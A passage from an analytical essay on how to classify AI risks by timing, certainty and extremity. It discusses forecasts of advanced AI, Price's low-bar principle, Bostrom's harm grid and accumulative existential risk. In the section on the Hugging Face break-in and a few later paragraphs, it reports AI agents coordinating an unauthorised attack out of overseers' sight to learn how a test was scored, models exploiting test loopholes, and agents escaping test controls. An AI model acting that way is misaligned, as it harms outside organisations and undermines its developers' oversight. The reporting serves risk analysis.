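The sweet spot exists only if people can foresee an effect before they lose the power to change it. That window may last many years for a slow technology, but for a fast one it may last a few months or not exist at all. As of December 2026, 5 to 15 years ahead is 2031 to 2041. If AI overtakes human experts before 2031, as some forecasters expect, today's trends will be a poor guide to that period. Researchers who want to use the method would then have to look two or three years ahead instead.

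The boundaries of the medium term also move. Baum defined his three periods as seen from 2019 and 2020 and warned that their contents would shift. Much of what counted as medium-term AI then is on sale now, so a 2020 policy paper that recommends preparing for "medium-term" systems may describe products its readers already use.

### Häggström's objection to "long-term"

Häggström's proposal to drop the term "long-term" depends on how much forecasts have changed. He starts from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which he considers the most ambitious and respected analysis of its time. Its median estimate for the arrival of AI that would transform civilisation was about three decades away. At the time, forecasters mainly compared trends in technology with biological benchmarks such as the computing power of the human brain. Häggström thinks they now also have to compare the best AI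 systems directly with people, and that this change is central to the much shorter estimates of recent years.

He adds that estimates seem to get shorter closer to San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have their offices. People there may know more about what is coming. Most of them may also have joined the companies because they already expected rapid progress.

His objection is strong if advanced AI is likely within years, and weaker if it isn't. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to both labels for reasons that depend less on when human-level AI arrives. They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is probably inaccurate because failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, "if not already".

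### Forecasts in late 2026

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular updates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

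In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent. METR's estimate is rough, and its staff would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

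Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in the autumn because AI was progressing so quickly in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI does best. A company can check whether a new training method produces a better model, much as a mathematician can check a proof, and it doesn't need a deep theory of why the method works. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a similarly short forecast in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview with Patel (2026).

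Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Kokotajlo in a conversation recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently. The improved systems then find further improvements, and the cycle lasts long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that the cycle would last that long, while Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would.

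Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large computing systems. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models themselves "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that industry researchers, who see engineering work speeding up around them, take it as a sign that AI will soon surpass them at everything else.

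The longest forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where most of the experts on the panel expect AGI before 2100. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports an intermediate forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of hundreds of people.

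| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
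| Patel, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, to Patel, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours, February 2026 | AGI, by a definition with four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
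| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 |

The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. An AI system could replace every researcher at a company without being able to overthrow a government. The panel's date is also later than it would be for AGI itself, because the institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and agreement may take years. Lee also cites the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. It ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

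The date of each survey also matters. According to Lee, the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of the evidence that changed Patel's mind. Recent experience also counts against the longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. This is good evidence about how fast AI has been improving, but it cannot show whether progress will slow before AI reaches the abilities in the table.

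Häggström's objection holds across this range of views. The panel's median forecast puts AGI 24 years away, and someone who trusts that figure could reasonably call the risk long-term. But Erdil, the more cautious party in his conversation with Kokotajlo, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about one in five. Few people would call a risk long-term if it had a one-in-five chance of arriving within about two years.

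A median is also the wrong date for deciding when to start preventive work. If the Metaculus forecast is correct and harm could begin as soon as AGI arrives, a seven-year project that started now and ended at the median date in 2033 would have an even chance of finishing too late. A three-year project that started now and ended in late 2029 would still have about a one-in-four chance of being late.

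Replacing "long-term" with "imminent" would be a mistake. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about a year and a half in three months, and a later update could move it back. A name based on capability, such as "risks from AI that surpasses human experts", stays accurate when forecasts change. Anyone who needs a date can add one and say whose forecast it is.

AI may cause serious harm before AGI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If only AGI could cause such an event, the event could be no more likely than the arrival of AGI by 2050, and the experts' median estimate for that is no more than about half. The medians come from separate surveys, so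 the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that many of the experts expect less advanced systems to cause harm on this scale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on a large number of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

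AI systems acted together against an outside organisation, in a way their developer had not approved, to achieve an aim of their own. Ten years earlier, most people would have classed such an event as a long-term concern. It now counts as a present harm in terms of timing. It began in July 2026, and the attack itself was over within days.

The break-in was partly an ordinary failure to secure a dangerous experiment, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and they hacked the wrong target. Better isolation might have prevented it, and agents working on an accountant's spreadsheets might never have attempted it. But the worry about losing control of AI has always included the worry that developers would fail to contain a capable system, and poor security is one way that could happen.

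People ended the attack and investigated it within weeks, so the incident does not show that AI can permanently escape human control. "Loss of control" is too broad to plot as a single point on the chart because it covers both agents that ignore limits for a few days, which already exist, and systems that nobody could ever stop. Such systems would need much greater capability, and forecasts of when they might arrive still range over decades.

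In 2020, AI agents that can coordinate a break-in would have belonged far to the right on Prunkl and Whittlestone's chart. In 2026 they belong on the left, with other current systems. The concern is the same, but current AI is more capable. An official who filed unauthorised action by AI agents under "long-term" in 2020 and never revisited the entry would have missed the change. If the official had instead written "AI agents that can break into computer systems without human direction", they could have checked each year whether such agents existed.

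Cotra, whose 2020 forecast was Häggström's starting point, was one of the METR investigators. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. A warning shot is a small present harm that is a sign of a larger one to come, so her description implies that the time to act is now, even though the main danger is in the future. Etzioni expected clear warning signs before advanced AI arrived and thought people could wait for them. If Cotra is right, anyone still waiting for another sign may start preventive work too late.

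## Certainty: how likely a harm is and how well it is understood

Whether it is wise to wait for another warning sign depends partly on how sure people are that the harm will happen. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe certainty as a scale from "relatively certain and well-understood" issues to "more uncertain and speculative" ones. These phrases combine how likely a harm is with how well people understand it, even though people can understand an unlikely harm well or a likely one poorly.

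### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who doubt that AI could cause human extinction often call the idea speculative. An article in The Conversation, which recommends focusing on "tangible" risks, describes superintelligence as "an even more speculative concept" than AI with general abilities. It compares people's understanding of such a machine to an ant's understanding of people. The comparison is about how well people could understand superintelligence, but a reader could easily take "speculative" to mean "unlikely".

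Calling an AI harm "uncertain" can mean that it is improbable, that there is little evidence about it, or that nobody can explain step by step how it would happen. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

A phone with face recognition will occasionally unlock for a stranger. Suppose the manufacturer tests it on many millions of pairs of faces and finds one false match in a million. The chance that a particular thief can unlock a particular phone is tiny, but the harm is well understood, because there is plenty of evidence and the mechanism is simple. A false match happens when two faces produce almost the same measurements.

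Fraud with cloned voices is likely and easy to explain, but hard to measure. A criminal copies someone's voice from a video, then uses it to phone that person's parents and ask for money. Someone will almost certainly fall for this in the coming week. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found ample evidence that people misuse AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often they do so or how much damage results.

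Chatbots often make things up, and these errors are easy to count, but why they happen is unclear. A law firm that asks a chatbot for precedents every day can expect it to invent a court case sometimes, and after several thousand questions the firm will know roughly how often. Usually nobody can trace a particular error to its cause, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside the models.

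| Harm | Is it likely? | Is there much evidence? | Is the mechanism clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's face unlocks a phone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals defraud people with cloned voices | Yes | Little about its scale | Yes |
| A chatbot invents a court case | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI causes human extinction | Disputed | Only indirect | Only in outline |

A harm can be likely even when there is little evidence for it. A lack of evidence that a new model can help someone build a weapon is reassuring only if competent people have looked hard for it. An unclear mechanism is a better reason to doubt that a harm will occur, because a harm that requires several unexplained steps won't happen if any of them fails. But harms can also occur before anyone understands the mechanism, as when chatbots invented court cases long before anyone could explain why.

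### The case for well-understood problems

Researchers who work on well-understood problems can usually tell whether their work helps. For example, a team that corrects a bank's lending software can count the loan refusals before and after the change. Researchers trying to control a machine that nobody has built cannot make such a comparison, and they may spend years on a method that turns out not to suit it. Present harms also have identifiable victims. Mittelstadt and Wachter point out that experts have warned about such harms for many years, and call them "real and here now".

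Andrew Ng's comparison of the dangers of AI to overpopulation on Mars is the best-known argument of this kind. He made it several times, with different emphasis. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he stressed how limited AI still was: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined a future Mars where people are dying of pollution and granted that this would be a pressing problem, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also allowed that some AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to others forming committees to study the danger, but did not want to join one.

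Ng claimed both that AI would not be dangerous for a very long time and that nobody could do useful work on the danger yet. The first claim is about likelihood, and either could be true without the other. Suppose a machine built a century from now has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, but engineers will build it using methods that nobody has yet imagined. Research today might achieve nothing, even though the danger is fairly likely. By contrast, a hospital's dosing software might have only a one-in-10,000 chance of recommending a lethal dose, and a programmer could remove the danger in an afternoon by setting a maximum dose.

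Both of Ng's claims are weaker now than when he made them. Few forecasters still expect advanced AI to take hundreds of years, and researchers now have capable systems to study. METR's investigators, for example, could examine how AI agents had coordinated a real attack. Ng's argument is still somewhat persuasive for anyone who thinks a future superintelligence will work too differently from today's agents for lessons from them to apply.

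### Price's principle and the *Nature* editorial

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it". He thinks people overlook this principle partly because it lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

The paper develops the reply to *Nature* that Price and Connelly drafted in July 2023. *Nature*'s editors had contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe with the confidence required, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell took it seriously. He calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless", but does not argue that AI will cause a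 catastrophe.

Price is right about the phrase "actual risks". A risk is a possible harm, so a harm that has never happened can still be an actual risk. But much of the editorial was about the effects of talking about doomsday, which his principle does not address. In a passage that the AI Now Institute republished, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to compete for it. They also thought company executives and technologists were dominating the discussion while other communities were left out. Those complaints could be correct even if the danger is real, and so could the separate charge that existential warnings distract from present harms.

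Price bases his view of the editors' responsibility on the philosopher Heather Douglas's 2007 argument that people should consider the consequences of being wrong. An emergency department tries hard to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack (a false negative), so it accepts many false positives, patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas concluded that scientists should not be exempt from thinking about the consequences of their errors. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside an existential risk, even an expert in the field, has the heavier burden of proof.

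### When a precaution is worth its cost

A short calculation can express the threshold in Price's principle as a number. Let *L* be the loss if the harm happens and *C* the cost of a precaution, measured in the same unit. The probability of the harm is *p* without the precaution and *q* with it.

- Expected cost without the precaution: *pL*
- Expected cost with the precaution: *C* + *qL*

The precaution pays if *C* + *qL* < *pL*. Subtracting *qL* from both sides gives *C* < (*p* − *q*)*L*, and dividing by *L* gives:

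*p* − *q* > *C*/*L*

The precaution therefore has to reduce the probability of harm by more than *C*/*L*. If it removes the danger completely, *q* is zero and the condition becomes *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a company wants to test how well its AI agents can hack. Isolating the test from the internet costs $2 million, and an escape would do $50 million of damage, so the ratio of cost to loss, *C*/*L*, is 4 per cent. If isolation reduces the chance of an escape from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, a drop of 7 percentage points, it saves an expected $3.5 million, which is more than it costs. If isolation reduces the chance only to 8 per cent, it saves an expected $1 million, which is less than it costs.

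The bar falls as the possible loss grows:

| Loss from an escape | Probability that a $2 million precaution must remove |
|---|---|
| $50 million | More than 1 in 25 |
| $5 billion | More than 1 in 2,500 |
| $500 billion | More than 1 in 250,000 |

Even the weaker form of isolation is well worth its cost when the potential loss is $5 billion, because 2 per cent of that is $100 million.

The condition also shows that Ng and Price disagree less than they seem to. Price's argument is about *p* and *L*, while Ng's claim about useful work is that research would hardly change *p*, which makes *p* − *q* almost zero. Someone can believe that extinction is fairly likely and would be an immense loss, and still refuse to fund a project that would not make it less likely. The low bar therefore supports investigating a danger, which usually costs little, more than it supports any particular remedy.

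A precaution that passes this test may still not be worth funding, because a government may not be able to afford every precaution that passes. Many organisations rank hazards with risk matrices, which are grids that combine likelihood and severity more coarsely.

### *Challenger* and commercial aviation

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed because of the cold. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe in a memo about six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

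NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation of the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. A delay that prevents the failure is worthwhile if it costs less than *pL*, the probability of the failure times the loss it would cause. The engineers' estimate would therefore have justified spending up to 1,000 times as much on the delay as the managers' figure.

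For AI, where eight billion people could die, Price suggests a much stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

AI has no clear equivalent of a single flight, so it is easier to compare risks over the same period. Someone who took a flight every day for ten years would have about a one-in-2,700 chance of being in a serious accident. Passengers also accept the danger because they want to get somewhere, so a full comparison would have to include what people would lose by delaying or giving up advanced AI. That loss is part of *C*.

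### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any activity by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can name a fortune large enough to make the offer look like a good bet. In the same way, a $100 precaution against a supposed loss of $1 quadrillion would break even in expectation if it reduced the probability of that loss by only one in 10 trillion.

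Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He also thinks the problem is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people give for disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer to anyone who accepts those probabilities, but it makes the argument depend on the source of those probabilities.

The threshold provides some further protection because a precaution has to lower the probability of the harm. An official can ask for evidence that it would, and a frightening story alone is not evidence of that. Price's principle is also less demanding than the view Baum described, that any nonzero probability of an AI takeover warrants attention. *C*/*L* is above zero unless the loss is infinite, so some dangers remain too improbable to act on.

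### Probabilities without data

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10 per cent. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no data, model or observation lay behind the number. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold thinks most people nevertheless assume that a figure from someone with Hubinger's title is an expert estimate. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

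Price had already answered a version of this objection. He points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to get rough, contested probabilities from experts' judgement. He sees no alternative to such estimates when doing nothing is itself one of the options. He calls the difference between the *Challenger* case and superintelligence one of degree, but it is a large difference, because the engineers had designed the system that failed and had data about it, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence to test.

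Leaving out the number does not solve the problem, though. One listener may take "a serious risk" to mean 1 per cent and another 50 per cent. An official who rejects a precaution because of its cost has, in effect, judged that it would reduce the probability of harm by less than *C*/*L*.

Sometimes a very rough estimate of the probability of harm is enough. If a precaution would halve that probability, and is worthwhile as long as it reduces it by more than 1 in 10,000, then it is worthwhile whether the probability is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. If it has to reduce the probability by more than 5 percentage points, it is worthwhile at 20 per cent but not at 1 per cent, so the quality of the estimate matters a great deal.

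### Precautions that create other dangers

Some precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe. In a 2026 report, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, urged the US government to consider how it might prevent China from achieving AGI first. His proposal includes preparing for possible military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a *South China Morning Post* article quoted in *Start Up No.2738* (Arthur, 2026). Stokes was writing about competition between the two countries, but someone could defend the same strikes as a precaution against dangerous AI.

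If a precaution adds a probability *r* of some other loss *M*, its full cost is *C* + *rM*. If the strikes lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raised the chance of an equally destructive nuclear war by 3, they would do more harm than good even if they cost nothing.

Price does not discuss this objection, but his principle can accommodate it if people apply the same low bar to the dangers of the precaution. *Nature*'s complaint about competition between countries is a related objection, because a warning that speeds up an arms race may increase the danger it describes. Companies have a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes their choice as either slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking a loss of control.

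### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act on AI risks the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may adopt measures that don't work or do harm if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Their evidence is much better for some risks than for others. They describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

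Some companies have already acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. This is a reasonable use of Price's principle, since the possible loss is enormous and a company can remove a safeguard that later proves unnecessary. But developers cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after publishing them, so they have a stronger reason to get the evidence before deciding to publish.

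Further testing won't necessarily reduce uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. They concluded that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

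They drew on evidence published before December 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, and Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations then raised concerns about oversight and a potential loss of control, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

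The claim that AI agents will sometimes break through their developers' limits is no longer speculative in any of the three senses. The step from there to a permanent loss of control is still an inference. One proposed route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. SiliconANGLE noted in September that no laboratory had announced a working version.

### Estimates of the chance of extinction

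Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares his figure with estimates from other prominent people:

| Person | Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI causes human extinction | 10 to 20% |
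| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI causes human extinction | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These figures do not all estimate the same thing. Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people survive, and only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline. The four also know one another's arguments, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. Gold dismisses Hubinger partly because Hubinger graduated only in 2019. That criticism does not apply to Hinton, a Nobel laureate with decades of experience. He called 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The lack of data is a problem for both men's views.

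*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Statement on AI Risk, argued that if the signatories thought current AI or the systems soon to replace it could kill everyone, the company heads among them should close their data centres at once. Hubinger thinks that existing models pose a low risk but that AI may soon improve itself enough to threaten everyone. According to a BBC report that Arthur quotes, he did not explain how it would kill people. Axios lists some possible routes, such as biological weapons and systems that copy themselves and resist being switched off. These routes are described only in outline, and nobody has reliable probabilities for their separate steps.

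The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the warnings could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Price advises people to ignore attacks on the motives of those who raise an alarm unless the attacks bear on their credibility. A financial interest does, but it is unclear whether this one gives the companies more reason to exaggerate the risks or to play them down. Hall herself said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values.

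The number of views a post about extinction gets does not indicate how likely extinction is. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to reach and the political climate and doubts that the argument had changed.

A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 270 times the risk faced over the same period by someone who takes a flight every day. But the flyer's risk comes from counting accidents, whereas Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Research cannot change the 10 per cent chance that a ten-sided die lands on a given number, but research on how AI systems behave could move Hubinger's estimate to 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Someone forced to bet today could treat the die and the estimate alike,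 but someone with a year to prepare would have good reason to spend part of it learning more about AI.

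## Extremity: how many are harmed, how badly and whether it can be undone

Extremity is the size of a harm, whatever its probability. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe extreme effects only as those "particularly large in scale", but the size of a harm has four parts:

- the number of people affected
- the severity for each person
- persistence, or how long the harm lasts
- reversibility, or whether anyone could undo the harm by trying

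Persistence is part of both extremity and timing, so the two dimensions overlap. Persistence differs from reversibility. Suppose a government's fraud-detection software wrongly stops a family's benefits. The error may last ten years if no official looks at the case, yet a clerk who noticed it could undo much of the damage by restarting the payments and refunding what the family missed. A leak of patients' genetic data may take only seconds, but nobody can make the data secret again.

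### Bostrom's grid

The best-known way to compare harms by size is a grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). Its two axes are scope, the size of the population at risk, and severity, which has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one does significant damage without completely ruining people's lives, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. In Bostrom's examples, the theft of a car is personal in scope and endurable in severity, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and genocide is local and crushing.

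AI harms fit into the same grid. Most of these examples are hypothetical:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal** (one person) | A music app recommends a dull song | A criminal with a cloned voice steals someone's savings | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian |
| **Local** (a region or distinct group) | A navigation app slightly slows one town's traffic | Software wrongly refuses loans across a district | Autonomous weapons massacre a village |
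| **Global** (all or most people alive) | Spam filters lose slightly more email | Most countries have high unemployment for several years | A pandemic designed with AI kills most people, but humanity recovers |
| **Trans-generational** (many generations) | AI transcription spreads a spelling mistake that lasts for centuries | People have much less privacy for centuries | AI surveillance keeps a brutal world dictatorship in power for centuries |
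| **Pan-generational** (almost all future generations) | An AI archive deletes the last recording of a folk song | Human culture becomes permanently less varied | AI causes human extinction |

Existential risks belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Besides extinction, Bostrom includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently stagnates, develops in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches a promising position and later ruins it. He observed that most discussion had covered only extinction.

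Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, had a simpler grid with six categories, none based on generations. Adding generations later let him distinguish a brief worldwide disaster from a permanent one, but it made scope a measure of both people and time. The later grid has no row for local harms that last many generations, so a district that stays poor for a century is classed as "local", just like one that recovers within a year. The grid also has no scale for reversibility, which appears mainly through the word "permanent" in the definition of a crushing harm.

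### Equal totals

To compare risks, Bostrom assumes for simplicity that value adds up across people, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Adding up harms the same way gives each risk a single total, but risks with equal totals can be very different.

Suppose a tax office's chatbot gives confusing advice that wastes an hour for each of a million people, and skewed sentencing software keeps 100 people in prison for an extra 10,000 hours each (almost 14 months). Each harm adds up to a million lost hours. Most of the taxpayers will forget the lost hour within a week, but some of the prisoners will lose their jobs and homes.

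Two harms can also match in number and severity but fall on different people. One bank's software might wrongly refuse 1,000 loans scattered across a country, while another's wrongly refuses 1,000 loans in a single poor town. People in the town cannot easily borrow from their neighbours, who have been refused too, and local shops lose customers. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off has a further reason to consider the second harm worse.

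Averages can hide harm even more than totals can. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which social media use was associated with higher wellbeing for some adolescents, lower wellbeing for others and little or no difference for the rest. If a chatbot raised the wellbeing of 90 users by one point each and lowered that of 10 users by nine points each, the average change would be zero. Li and colleagues recommend following individual users over time, but warn that a badly designed search for affected subgroups can produce unreliable findings.

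### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The grid sorts harms by size but not by how they come about. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes control of computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips. Each gain makes it harder to stop, and it eventually destroys humanity.

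On the "accumulative" route, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, which has four steps:

1. Separate disturbances begin. Criminals break into household devices, deepfakes pollute the news, and automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.
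2. The disturbances spread through connected systems. An error by one trading program, for example, can set off a chain of automatic responses from others.
3. They make one another worse. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
4. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. Blackouts bring down unstable financial markets, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

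A calculation shows how a threshold could work. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units without collapsing, and AI-related harms reduce this capacity by 2 units a year. It could survive a shock of 50 units at any time in the first 25 years. After 26 years its capacity would be 100 − (26 × 2) = 48 units, so the same shock would cause a collapse.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this process to a financial crisis. During decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still coped with shocks and nobody had to tighten the rules. Once reserves fell low enough, a single shock could spread from bank to bank.

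### Evidence for the accumulative route

The distinctive claim in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that society is becoming less able to recover from harm. Growing numbers of deepfakes and lost jobs would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because they could also occur in a society that repaired the damage as fast as it happened.

Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A government could similarly rehearse a power cut in its hospitals every two years and time how long they take to return to normal. If recovery times grew in hospitals that relied heavily on AI but not in similar hospitals that used little of it, that would be evidence for the hypothesis. Steady or falling times would be evidence against it.

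Researchers could also test whether harms in one area worsen harms in another. For example, after a wave of fake emergency videos in one region, they could check whether people there were more likely than people elsewhere to ignore a real flood warning.

Such comparisons matter because causes are hard to separate. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. Kasirzadeh also proposes computer simulations that could check whether her four steps fit together, but their results would depend on how strongly the programmers assumed that one system affects another.

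### Ord's decisive moment

Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". He used "catastrophe" to mean a single event, not a combination of events that is "bad in sum".

Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than this suggests, because Ord's sentence defines a catastrophe, while Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about what leads to one. In her scenario, the cyberattack could be the decisive moment, because humanity might still have recovered if it had acted the day before. She also notes that Ord described climate change as a gradual process that combines small effects from everyone's choices. His definition would exclude only a series of harms that never reached a point of no return.

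### Gradual disempowerment

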